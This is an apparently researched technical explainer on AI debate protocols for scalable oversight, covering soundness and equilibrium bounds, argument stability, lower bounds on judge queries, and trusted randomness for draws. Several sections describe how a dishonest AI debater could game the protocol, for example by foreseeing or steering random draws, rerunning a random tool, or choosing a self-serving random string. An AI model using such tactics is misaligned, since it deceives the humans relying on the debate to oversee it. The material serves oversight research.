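The soundness theorem limits the reward a dishonest prover can earn, and the completeness theorem guarantees an honest one at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Together they show that a prover seeking the largest reward will answer nearly all questions correctly. The equilibrium theorem shows that at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads, the prover answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly, or 5% when ε = 0.01.

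The proof is a short comparison that is easiest to follow if we measure payoffs in units of the opening reward, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Suppose the prover is wrong on a fraction γ of questions.

- The best estimator would hold it to 1 − γ + ε, where the ε comes from the margin η. The actual estimator may fall short of the best by another ε, so the prover earns at most 1 − γ + 2ε.
- By switching to honesty, the prover would earn at least 1 − 2ε. The 2ε allows for questions on which it can't answer some subclaim or its argument is unstable.
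- At an approximate equilibrium, the prover is less than ε away from the most it could earn, so 1 − γ + 2ε must be more than 1 − 3ε.

It follows that γ is less than 5ε.

All of these allowances have to be small compared with the opening reward, which shrinks with every division. The margin η must be ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, and the two conditions on honest arguments may each fail on at most that same fraction of questions. Substituting this η into the estimator's size gives

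*O*(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² · ρ²ᵈ⁺²/ε²).

The table shows the result for six subclaims per division, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01. The sizes leave out the unknown constant factor.

| Divisions | Margin η | Each condition may fail on | Size of estimator per bit of question | Subclaims at the bottom of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000625 | 1 question in 1,600 | 4 × 10¹² | 6 |
| 3 | 0.000039 | 1 question in 25,600 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 216 |
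| 5 | 0.0000024 | 1 question in 409,600 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 7,776 |

With these settings, the proof's bound on the estimator's work is far larger than the work of examining every subclaim in the tree. Deeper debates widen the gap, because each division multiplies the bound by about ρ² and the size of the tree by *q*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol has an advantage over checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than *q*. According to the formula, the bound grows more slowly than the tree only when *q* exceeds ρ², so for ρ = 4 each division needs more than 16 subclaims. But then 2^(3*q*) is at least 2⁵¹, or about two thousand trillion, and the debate would have to be extremely deep for the slower growth to make up for that.

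The proof allows these sizes, but an estimator may need much less. In the pipe debate, the estimator only had to look at the meter and divide its doubt by six. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether there is a matching lower limit. The requirement on honest arguments is harder to set aside, because with five divisions the prover must have a stable argument, and know the answer to every part of it, on all but a few questions in a million.

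Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a developer could use the prover's average reward to judge whether training had succeeded, because that average falls below a known threshold if the prover can't find stable arguments that it can answer. This works only if the estimator is close to its best reply, since a gullible estimator can give even a dishonest prover a high reward. In the pipe debate, an estimator that believed everything would give the dishonest prover an average reward of 0.194, seven times what an honest prover gets from an honest estimator.

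### Calibrated against whom?

Whether the protocol rewards the estimator for calibrated probabilities depends on the opponent, as the last-round payment shows. The following figures are derived from the rules and don't appear in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper.

Suppose the estimator believes that the final claim is true with probability 0.7. If the prover knows no more than that, it can't profit from a report of 0.7, since either bet gains it nothing on average. If the estimator reports 1, the prover says "too high" and gains 0.3 on average.

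Now suppose the prover knows whether the claim is true. Against a report of 0.7, it says "too low" when the claim is true and gains 0.3, and says "too high" when the claim is false and gains 0.7. The estimator's average loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the estimator reports 1, it loses nothing when the claim is true and 1 when it is false. Its average loss is then 0.3, so it does better by claiming a certainty that it doesn't have.

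| Report | Average loss if the prover knows no more | Average loss if the prover knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each loss in the last column is 1 minus the payment under a rule that pays when a single sampled answer matches the truth. That rule encourages everyone to exaggerate, and the last round becomes equivalent to it when the opponent always bets the right way.

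Most provers would be somewhere in between. Suppose the prover has a check that exposes half of all false claims and never rejects a true one. The check rejects 15% of claims, and about 82% of the rest are true. The estimator's best report is then about 0.82, with an average loss of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for reporting its true belief of 0.7. In general, the estimator does best by reporting the median of the beliefs the prover might hold.

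The game therefore rewards probabilities that this particular opponent can't exploit, which is a weaker property than a proper scoring rule provides. The worse the opponent is at finding mistakes, the weaker the property. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an example of a test that is easy to pass. If the only requirement is that the average forecast match the average outcome, a forecaster can pass by repeating the previous outcome every time. When wet and dry days alternate, this forecaster is wrong every day after the first, yet its average forecast almost exactly matches the average outcome.

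The soundness theorem rules out the worst case by allowing the estimator to consult the prover's strategy, so it can use whatever the prover knows. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Gurkenglas asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model. He thought the prover shouldn't be able to hide anything from the estimator if the estimator can also see the prover's reasoning or context. He accepted that a much stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

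A developer could train the estimator with a proper scoring rule instead. Guan and Hou (2026) used a Brier score with small language models in *When Debate Fails*, but calibration didn't reliably improve.

### An average over many questions

The soundness theorem averages over the questions used in training. With a margin of 0.000625, a prover could win the full last-round stake on one question in 1,600 and still satisfy the bound, provided it earned nothing extra elsewhere. The theorem allows these questions to all be of one kind. If the equilibrium theorem allows errors on up to 5% of questions, those errors could also all fall on the subject where a wrong answer does the most damage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payment as imperfectly correlated with correctness and believe, but haven't proved, that their protocol needs an average-case analysis. Li and colleagues, who include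 several of the same researchers, have since found a different protocol with a guarantee for each question.

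## Which true arguments can win, and are probabilities needed at all?

An honest prover with a true claim can still do badly if small errors in its subclaims cause large errors in the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate guarantees a reward only for arguments where those errors stay limited. The protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026 works for exactly the same arguments, and it doesn't require anyone to report a probability.

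### Measuring how delicate an argument is

Suppose a claim rests on *q* subclaims with correct answers *c*₁ to *c*_q, and a combining rule *f* turns any list of answers into a conclusion. Now draw a list of answers *z* at random, in any way at all. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every such way of drawing and every ε,

if P(*zᵢ* ≠ *cᵢ*) ≤ ε for each subclaim *i*, then P(*f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*c*)) ≤ ρε.

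The limit has to hold in every case, whether the errors all occur at once or no two ever coincide.

Li and colleagues point out that the smallest possible ρ equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a number from the theory of how many inputs an algorithm must look at. A set of subclaims is *sensitive* if reversing all the answers in it, and no others, changes the conclusion. Each sensitive set gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of the sets containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under these limits. Finding it is a *linear program*, a problem whose goal and limits are all weighted sums.

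To see why this number is ρ, suppose the largest total is 4. Dividing every weight by 4 gives probabilities that add up to 1. Use them to pick one sensitive set at random, and reverse its answers. The conclusion is then always wrong, while each subclaim is wrong at most a quarter of the time, so ρ is at least 4. ρ can't be more than 4, because any worse way of drawing the answers would give weights with a total above 4.

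Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*. Here the dual gives each subclaim a weight. The weights in each sensitive set must add up to at least 1, and the aim is to minimize the total weight. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the original problem as packing sets and the dual as hitting them. The two programs always have the same optimal value, a result that *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits to Tal. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) treat each weight as the probability that a checker looks at that subclaim's answer. The checker therefore looks at an average of at least one answer in any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion.

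When the combining rule only counts, no linear program is necessary. If *k* subclaims hold and the conclusion needs *m* of them, overturning it takes *k* − *m* + 1 errors, and

ρ = *k*/(*k* − *m* + 1).

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All *q* subclaims must hold, and all do | 1 | *q* |
| A majority of 99 must hold, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| A majority of 99 must hold, and 66 do | 17 | 3.9 |
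| A majority of 99 must hold, and all do | 50 | 2.0 |
| All *q* subclaims must hold, but one fails, so the answer is no | 1 | 1 |

The last row doesn't follow from the formula, because its conclusion is a "no". Only the failed subclaim matters, so an error of ε in that subclaim causes an error of at most ε in the conclusion. A prover that knows a counterexample therefore has the most stable argument possible.

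### Proofs are delicate and piles of evidence are not

A step-by-step proof is a conjunction, since one bad step makes it invalid. A proof of 1,024 steps has a ρ of 1,024 if the prover lists all the steps at once. Splitting it in half ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each split, but these multiply to 2¹⁰, which is again 1,024. The contract in which every clause has to be right has the same problem.

Suppose a prover defends a true claim with a correct proof of 1,000 steps in prover-estimator debate, and the developer has set the stakes for ρ = 4 and one division. The prover would earn 0.0625 against an honest estimator. A dishonest estimator can report that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely. The prover then misses the opening reward and finds no contradiction in the middle round. In the last round it can only show that one step has a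 probability of 1 instead of 0.999, so it earns 0.001. An honest estimator facing an obfuscated proof would report the same probabilities. The protocol therefore can't give the true proof a large reward without either letting false proofs beat estimators or raising the last stake far above the opening reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that this restriction makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because soundness doesn't depend on stability. Li and colleagues go further and treat the restriction as natural, because if people's judgements are fuzzy, an argument that collapses when one of them changes deserves suspicion. That is a good reason to distrust a conclusion that 50 papers out of 99 support, but not a mathematical proof, where each step can be certain and the conclusion still needs all of them.

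Often the same claim also has a stable argument. Arguing that a huge number *x* is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor gives a ρ of 10 at every division. The prover could instead use the Miller–Rabin test, which checks *x* using a randomly chosen number called a base. A prime passes for every base, while an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of them. With a hundred random bases and the rule that *x* is prime if it passes for at least half of them, a true prime has a ρ of 100/51, or about 2. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests that together make it likely that the code works, even if no single test is convincing.

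### The error in the 2025 version

In the June 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, the estimator took the subclaims in order and stated the probability of each one given the answers already drawn. A trusted random draw then settled that subclaim's answer before the estimator went on to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability by how far the conclusion could move if each of these conditional probabilities changed by less than ε. Their main theorem was wrong. According to the corrected paper of July 2026, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired it by using *marginal* probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim without conditioning on the other answers.

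The leaking pipe with six joints shows how conditional probabilities can go wrong. The figures below follow from the 2025 rules, not from the correction. Exactly one joint leaks, and nobody knows which. An honest estimator gives the first joint a 5/6 probability of being sound. If every draw comes up "sound", its probabilities for the remaining joints are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and finally 0.

In one debate out of six, the first five joints all come up sound, so the estimator has to give the sixth a probability of 0 of being sound. Under the 2025 rules, the next round started from that 0. The prover could choose the sixth joint and say "too low", and the judge would find the joint sound five times in six. A prover that knew nothing about the leak would earn 0.31 on average in the last round by choosing the best joint after every draw.

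The estimator could avoid this only by giving every joint a probability of 5/6, regardless of the earlier draws. But that treats the joints as independent, which also lets the prover earn something, either from a contradiction or from an opening report that is too high. So a prover that is always wrong can always earn something, whereas under the 2025 theorem it could earn no more than an arbitrarily small margin.

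Under the corrected rules, the next round starts from the chosen joint's marginal probability. This probability is 5/6 no matter which joint the draw picked as leaking, so the prover gains nothing on average.

The correction also changed how fast the stakes grow. Under the 2025 rules, they grew by a factor of 1/*r* at each division, with *r* = ε(1 − ρ)/4. The main theorem used ρ = 1/2, so with ε = 0.1, *r* was 1/80 and each stake was 80 times the one before. The corrected rule is *r* = 1/ρ, where ρ now measures something different. For an argument with ρ = 4, the stakes grow only fourfold at each division.

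### What became of voting

A ρ of one half means that errors shrink as they pass from step to step towards the conclusion. The 2025 version offered a way to do this for any argument with enough independent evidence. It replaced each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence and repeated the voting at every level, much as von Neumann had proposed in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The number of pieces grew exponentially with depth. With nine votes at each of five levels, each original judgement would have needed 9⁵ = 59,049 independent pieces of evidence.

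Voting looked so effective because the old definition of stability kept errors from clustering. Suppose nine pieces of evidence all support a step, and each is wrong with probability at most 10%, regardless of whether the others are wrong. The majority is then wrong less than one time in a thousand. But if only the marginal probabilities are limited to 10%, five errors can occur together, and the majority can be wrong 18% of the time, which gives a ρ of 9/5. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims, because any sensitive set can have a weight of 1.

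Voting now makes a long proof slightly harder to win with. A proof with a thousand necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. If nine unanimous pieces of evidence support each step and the prover offers all 9,000 as subclaims, ρ is 1,000 × 9/5, or 1,800. The July 2026 paper drops the voting section.

Another weakness of the technique, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admitted from the start, is that asking the judge more questions cannot by itself establish that evidence is independent. Nine studies that rely on one faulty data set will be wrong together. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, tries to formalize this problem, but its author doesn't work on debate and says that no specialist has checked the argument.

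### A protocol without probabilities

Three of the four people behind the October 2026 protocol are those who corrected the earlier one, and the fourth is Brown-Cohen. The prover begins by answering the main question yes or no. Each round then has three steps:

1. **State.** The prover divides the current claim into subclaims and gives a definite answer to every one. Together the answers must imply what the prover said about the claim, or it loses.
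2. **Object.** The opponent computes ρ for these answers. If ρ is above a limit fixed in advance, the prover loses.
3. **Draw.** Otherwise, the opponent picks one subclaim at random. The chance of each is its weight in the dual linear program, divided by the total weight. The next round is about that subclaim.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

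An honest prover with a stable argument that it can answer in full wins every time. The proof that a dishonest one can't is short. If the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong, some of its answers to the subclaims must be wrong too, and correcting them would change the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive set. By the rule of the dual, that set has a weight of at least 1, while the total weight is at most ρ. So the draw lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and the prover starts the next round with another wrong answer to defend. After *d* rounds, the judge exposes it with probability at least

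1/ρᵈ.

The opponent doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. Suppose a claim is false, but the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support it. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random will find a wrong one about a quarter of the time.

The weights matter more when the subclaims play different roles. Suppose a drug works if its main trial was properly randomized and a majority of nine replications agree, and the prover says that all ten subclaims hold. A flaw in the trial could overturn the conclusion by itself, so the trial gets a weight of 1. It would take five failed replications to overturn it, so each replication gets a weight of 1/5. The weights add up to 2.8, so the opponent picks the trial 36% of the time and each replication 7% of the time. If the trial wasn't properly randomized, the opponent finds out 36% of the time. If five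 replications failed, the opponent also finds one of them 36% of the time, so the prover gains nothing by lying about the replications instead.

A single debate rarely exposes a lie. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. But an honest prover never loses, so the developer can repeat the debate and reject any prover that loses once. After 293 debates, at least 99% of wrong answers have been exposed. For *d* rounds, about ρᵈ log *n* debates make a missed error very unlikely, where *n* is the length of the question. By comparison, with 99 papers or other subclaims at each division, examining everything at the bottom of the three-round tree would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements.

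Most of this saving comes from the rule against delicate arguments, not from the choice of weights. An opponent that picked among the 99 subclaims uniformly at random would hit one of the 17 errors about one time in six in each round, and would expose the lie after three rounds about one time in 198. If the prover could instead base its case on 50 papers, with one of them wrong, the same opponent would expose the lie one time in 970,299.

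The repetition also makes the protocol fragile if judges make random mistakes, because the theory treats a judge's answer as the truth. If judges answered 1% of the final questions wrongly, an honest prover would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. The developer would have to put each final question to several judges, or count losses instead of rejecting a prover after the first loss.

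### How the two designs compare

| | Prover-estimator debate (corrected 2026) | Li and colleagues' protocol (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against wrong answers | On average over many questions | For each question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with the prover committing first | Dominant strategies |
| What the random draw selects | Answers to the subclaims | The subclaim to examine next |
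| Who decides where the debate goes | The prover | The draw |
| What the opponent must be able to do | State probabilities that this prover can't tell from the truth | Work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims |

A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the other player does. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can't rely on a dominant strategy, because it has to adapt to each prover. Li and colleagues argue that training finds dominant strategies more stably and easily.

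For the opponent, the claim of dominance holds only approximately, and only for the repeated debate. In a single debate, an opponent that knew where the lie was would do better to challenge it directly than to draw at random. Over enough repetitions, an opponent that draws at random as prescribed wins nearly every time, so knowing where the lie is would add little.

With 99 papers at each division, the opponent only has to count the papers that the prover relies on and pick one, whereas an estimator would need probabilities for 2⁹⁹ combinations. But for an arbitrary combining rule, there may be almost as many sensitive sets as combinations, and the dual has a condition for each set. The saving is therefore largest when the rule has a simple structure, such as a vote.

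An ordinary program could play the opponent, since the opponent never judges a subclaim and only has to compute the weights and make the draw. This makes the protocol similar to the spot checks in *How to Avoid Debate*, which Chen and colleagues designed for plans that tolerate a few wrong human answers. Li and colleagues point out that these spot checks are the special case in which every answer gets the same weight. In that case, a plan that tolerates errors in 1% of its answers has a ρ of at most about 100. Neither method covers everything the other does, since Chen and colleagues need the whole plan in advance, while Li and colleagues let the prover make up the subclaims during the debate.

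So stable arguments don't need reported probabilities. Those probabilities let an opponent express doubt without naming the flaw, and choosing a subclaim at random serves the same purpose if the rules guarantee that flaws can't be rare. Both designs are equally limited, because both exclude delicate arguments.

### How much any protocol has to ask

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no set of rules could do much better on the same argument. They give the checking side strong advantages. An honest opponent and the judge work as one checker, which sees the complete tree of subclaims from the start and can talk to the prover without limit. The checker may ask the human judge *m* questions in all, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The tree has *d* levels, every division has a ρ of at least some fixed value, and the questions at the bottom are all different.

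The theorem says that there is then another possible judge, who would make the main answer come out the other way, but whom the checker can hardly tell from the actual one:

|chance of accepting with the actual judge − chance of accepting with the other judge| ≤ *m*/ρᵈ.

A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε about both judges must therefore ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, that minimum is 63 questions, while the protocol asks 293. If both numbers grow with ρᵈ, no checker can improve on the protocol by more than a modest factor. The lower limit is written Ω(ρᵈ), where Ω means "at least a constant times".

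The proof relies on finding a step that the checker rarely asks about. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and the checker asks about 100 of them. However it chooses them, there is a step it asks about at most one time in ten. If a second judge disagrees with the actual one only on that step, the argument fails for the second judge, but the checker notices at most one time in ten. For other combining rules, the linear program gives a sensitive set that receives at most a share 1/ρ of the checker's questions. Applying this at each of the d levels reduces the share to 1/ρᵈ. Li and colleagues note that the composition theory of Gilmer and colleagues gives the same rate when the questions at the bottom are independent.

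The bound counts both the questions the opponent asks the human judge and those the judge answers to settle the debate. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree with a single judgement at the end, but only because its honest debaters first work through all *q*ᵈ subclaims at the bottom.

The theorem also applies to only one tree at a time. The list of intervals without factors takes a lot of work to check, but a prover can use the Miller–Rabin argument for the same number instead. The theorem requires the questions at the bottom of the tree to differ because one answer may settle many of them if they are the same.

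### Judges who are not black boxes

The theorem depends most on the assumption that the human judge is a *black box*, meaning that the only way to learn how the judge would answer a question is to ask it, and the answers to other questions reveal nothing about it. The imaginary judge in the proof can therefore agree with a real person about 999 steps and disagree about the remaining one for no reason. Real people are more consistent than that. Someone who rejects one study because it had no control group will probably reject the next such study too. A protocol that could rely on such consistency might need fewer questions, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

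Chen and colleagues show how large the effect can be when the regularity is mathematical. For black-box judges, they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover can't efficiently convince a checker about every computation, for much the same reason as above. They then assume the source of answers follows a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula with only small powers of its input. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if two lines agree at a point picked at random from a million, they are almost certainly the same line. Similarly, two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at no more than *D* points, so a false set of answers can't differ from the true one in just a few places.

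Their protocol uses this as follows:

1. The prover encodes all the questions that the computation asks in one polynomial and all the answers in another. It commits to both cryptographically, which works like handing over sealed envelopes.
2. The prover shows, with a short cryptographic argument, that the computation ends in "yes" if those are the questions and answers.
3. The checker picks a random point. The prover opens both polynomials there, and the checker asks the source one question to see whether the answer matches.

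A single question to the source is enough, however delicate the computation. For a computation with a million steps and a source of degree 100, a false polynomial of answers agrees with the true one at no more than 100 million points. If the checker picks one of 2¹²⁸ points at random, the chance that the two polynomials agree there is less than one in 10³⁰. The guarantee holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography.

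The random point is almost never one of the original questions, which is a problem when the answers come from a human judge. Somebody can extend a database's entries to a polynomial and compute its value anywhere, but the checker would have to ask a human judge about something that lies between two questions, and it isn't clear what that would mean. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards handling sources of answers that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might describe people better than polynomials do.

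Li and colleagues think it implausible that a protocol could open the black box completely, since this would require something like reading the code that produces a person's judgement. They are more hopeful about a weaker assumption about the judge, or an opponent that does more than draw at random. Their own opponent can solve the problems that the prover can solve, but it doesn't use this ability. They leave open whether some protocol could use it, or the limits on what the prover can compute, against a dishonest prover.

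## Why must the randomness be trusted, and who can supply it?

Every protocol described so far relies on a random draw, including Li and colleagues' protocol without probabilities. The guarantees hold only if the draw meets three requirements:

1. Each debater fixes its report before the draw.
2. No debater can predict the draw or steer it.
3. The judge can confirm both of these.

### How to cheat with a bad draw

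A reporter who sees the random draw before reporting may be able to win without knowing anything about the claim. In the version of the binarized rule that uses two random numbers, the reporter wins if the claim is true and the report is above at least one of the numbers, or if the claim is false and the report is below at least one. If the numbers are 40 and 80, a reporter who has seen them can report 60 and win either way.

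In prover-estimator debate, seeing the draw early helps the estimator less, because it still has to defend its report in later rounds. In the debate over six fertilizer studies, an honest prover earns 0.0625 from an honest estimator. Suppose the sampled answer is "yes" when a random number *u* is no greater than the reported probability, and the estimator sees that *u* is 0.9. It can report slightly less than 0.9 to get a "no". It then avoids losing 0.0625 and loses only 0.025 later for its error of 0.1. This benefits the estimator whenever *u* is above 0.75, and it lowers the honest prover's average reward to about 0.055.

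An estimator that can choose the sampled answer does much more damage. Suppose it reports 0.5 and then picks "no". The honest prover, who answered yes, gets nothing in the opening and bets that 0.5 is too low. The estimator gives each of the four supporting studies a probability of 0.875, which is consistent with 0.5, and picks a combination in which one of them fails. The prover loses 0.125 in that round and wins back 0.125 when the judge rules on a study. It ends up with zero, whereas fair draws would have given it an average of 0.156. If the estimator reports 0.99 and picks "no" both times, the honest prover ends up with about −0.245.

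A prover that can foresee the draw can also profit, even when the estimator makes no mistake. Suppose the estimator's honest opening report is 0.6 and its later numbers agree with it. The prover normally can't gain anything in the middle round. But if it knows which conclusion the draw will produce, it can say "too low" before every "yes" and "too high" before every "no". That earns it 0.12 on average, about twice an honest prover's usual total.

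In doubly-efficient debate, a prover that controls the draw never has to lie about a probability. It can correctly report that three in four people would find a flaw in a caffeine study, then choose the answer "no flaw" to keep the study in the review. If the opponent disputes the 3/4, the judge's sample confirms it and the prover wins. The prover can do this at every step where both answers are possible, and so lead the review to the conclusion it wants.

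The judge also needs to know which random number belongs to which report. Suppose a prover states a 25% chance of "yes", draws from a perfectly fair source, and discards up to three "no" results. It will get a "yes" 68% of the time. Testing the source would not detect this, so the judge needs a record that ties each report to a single later draw.

### Adding two numbers on a circle

In the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters make the draw together. After the prover states its probability, each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers modulo 1, which means it drops the whole-number part of the sum. If the copies answer 0.85 and 0.77, the sum is 1.62 and the result is 0.62.

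The result is uniform, meaning that every value is equally likely, as long as one of the numbers is uniform and independent of the other. Call the uniform number *U* and the other one *V*, and imagine the interval from 0 to 1 bent into a circle. Adding a fixed value *v* turns the circle by that amount. The values of *U* that end up between 0 and *p* therefore lie on an arc of the same length *p*, and so

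P(*U* + *v* modulo 1 ≤ *p*) = *p*.

Since *U* is independent of *V*, knowing *V* doesn't change the probabilities for *U*. The equation therefore holds for every value of *V*, and so also on average. If the prover states a probability *p*, the bit is 1 with probability exactly *p*, even if the other debater chose its number carefully.

Isolation makes the numbers independent. A debater that had already seen the 0.85 could choose the outcome. With a stated probability of 3/4, it could answer 0.77 to produce 0.62 and get a "yes", or answer 0.05 to produce 0.90 and get a "no". For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of a model, or removing the earlier messages from its context before asking for the number.

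Isolation doesn't help if the honest copy's number is easy to guess. Suppose an honest copy answers 0.73 three times in ten. The dishonest debater may be another copy of the same model, so it may be able to guess that 0.73 is likely. It can choose its own number on the assumption that the honest copy will answer 0.73, and will then get its target result at least three times in ten.

The opponent can't reject random bits it dislikes by stopping the debate, because the judge then tests only the stated probability. An honest prover almost always passes that test, so stopping helps a dishonest opponent only if the prover would have been even more likely to win if the debate had continued.

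The Lean version of the protocol drops the joint draw and takes its random numbers from outside the debate. Prover-estimator debate does the same, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify "trusted randomness" for each draw. One number is enough even to choose among 64 combinations of studies. The judge divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 64 pieces, each as long as the probability of its combination, and picks the combination whose piece contains the number.

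### Sealed envelopes and public beacons

A developer that runs both debaters on its own computers can use an ordinary random number generator that neither model can access. That is probably enough for training, but a regulator or customer who didn't witness the draw has to trust the developer that it was random.

In 1981 Manuel Blum described how two people who trust neither each other nor an outsider could flip a coin by telephone. One of them chooses a number and sends a *commitment* to it, which works like a sealed envelope in that the receiver can't read the number and the sender can't change it. The other then announces a number, the first reveals theirs, and they add the two. The commitment serves the same purpose as keeping copies of a model apart, but it relies on a cryptographic assumption instead of isolation.

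The person with the envelope learns the result first and can refuse to open it. If the judge then flips a fresh coin, a cheat who wants "yes" can open the envelope only when the result is "yes" and otherwise get a second try. Even if both flips are fair, the final result is then "yes" three times in four.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that longer exchanges can't fully remove this advantage. In any two-party protocol with *r* rounds that must still produce a coin flip when somebody quits, one of the parties can bias the result by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*. In a debate, the judge can easily avoid this problem by counting a refusal to continue as a loss, so a debater who wants to win gains nothing by quitting. But an honest debater whose computer crashes also loses.

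A *public randomness beacon* publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule, so anyone can later check that a debater's time-stamped report came before the number. The US standards agency NIST designed its beacon to publish 512 random bits every minute. Users must trust NIST not to choose the bits or leak them early. Another beacon, drand, reduces this risk by splitting the work among many organizations, so that cheating would require a large enough group of them to collude.

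Beacons work better for protocols that need fewer random numbers in sequence. In doubly-efficient debate, the prover must state each probability before it sees the number for that step, so a thousand steps would take a thousand numbers, or nearly 17 hours at one a minute. Prover-estimator debate with five divisions needs only six numbers. Many debates can share one published number if each combines it with its own serial number in a fixed way, but all their reports must be submitted before the number is published.

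### Can a language model make the draw itself?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that language models, without help, are bad at saying "yes" with a given probability. This is a problem for the simpler alternative to a trusted random draw, which is to ask the debater to say "yes" with the probability it has just stated.

In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models had to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When they reasoned before answering, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each picked the likelier action in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal, and Nemotron did so in all but 46. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points, probably because a model that thinks about which answer to give finds a reason to prefer the likelier one.

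Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models for a single yes-or-no draw with a 0.7 chance of "yes", and repeated the request in 1,000 separate calls. Only Llama 4 passed a statistical test. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, were off by 0.32, about the same error as answering "yes" every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced GPT-4o's error only from 0.31 to 0.21.

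A debater that always picks the likelier answer can wreck a debate even if it reports every probability honestly. Suppose a conclusion is "yes" only if six independent judgements all come out "yes", each with probability 0.7. The conclusion should be "yes" about 12% of the time, but this debater will reach "yes" every time.

The same weakness affects the joint draw, which needs an honest copy to produce a uniform number. Zhao and colleagues also asked for uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and all eleven models failed when they had to give one number per call. The answers would have to move by an average of 0.15 for the best models and 0.51 for the worst to be evenly spread. The answers of a model that always gave 0.5 would have to move by an average of 0.25.

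Models can judge probabilities better than they can sample from them. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 could judge fairly well whether a list of 100 coin flips fitted a given probability. But when they asked four models for 100 draws at each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, the share of "ones" was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Always choosing the likelier answer would give an error of about 25 points, and perfect sampling about 3, because 100 draws rarely match the probability exactly. Llama 3.1's error fell from about 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a "one" to about 12 with the best wording, which gave both probabilities.

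Xiao and colleagues reduced the error by having a computer propose fair coin flips, recorded as 1 or 0, and asking the model only whether to accept each flip. To produce 1s with probability 0.7, the model should accept every 1 and three of every seven 0s. This lowered Llama 3.1's average error from about 20 points to 6, partly because the model no longer supplies all the randomness.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) got good results without an outside source of randomness by telling the model to write a random string first and then calculate its answer from the string. To answer "yes" 70% of the time, a model might add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by ten, and say "yes" if the remainder is between 0 and 6. As with adding numbers on a circle, many slightly uneven characters can add up to a nearly uniform result. Without this prompt, GPT-4o always chose the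 likelier side of a 0.3/0.7 coin. The prompt removed 92% of its error, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 matched a computer's random number generator.

They also tested whether an opponent could predict the draws. A model played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns in past moves. With the string prompt, its average score stayed near zero, as expected from random play, but it lost when told only to choose randomly. However, a debating opponent might share the model's weights, which those programs didn't. A debater that writes its own string could also write one that leads to the answer it wants.

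The draws must also be unpredictable, even when their frequencies are right. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, five models came close to 50% on a fair coin once they could see their earlier choices, but they did so by switching sides in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. A fair coin would switch half the time, so an opponent could predict most of the models' choices.

A tool that generates random numbers mostly solves the problem. The three frontier models in *Do Language Models Mix?* used the tool for every decision and chose the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times out of 960, where exact sampling would give 166 on average. Those models had no incentive to cheat, but a debater that runs the tool itself could run it again after an unfavorable result, so the judge's software should run it instead.

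### Could an average replace the draw?

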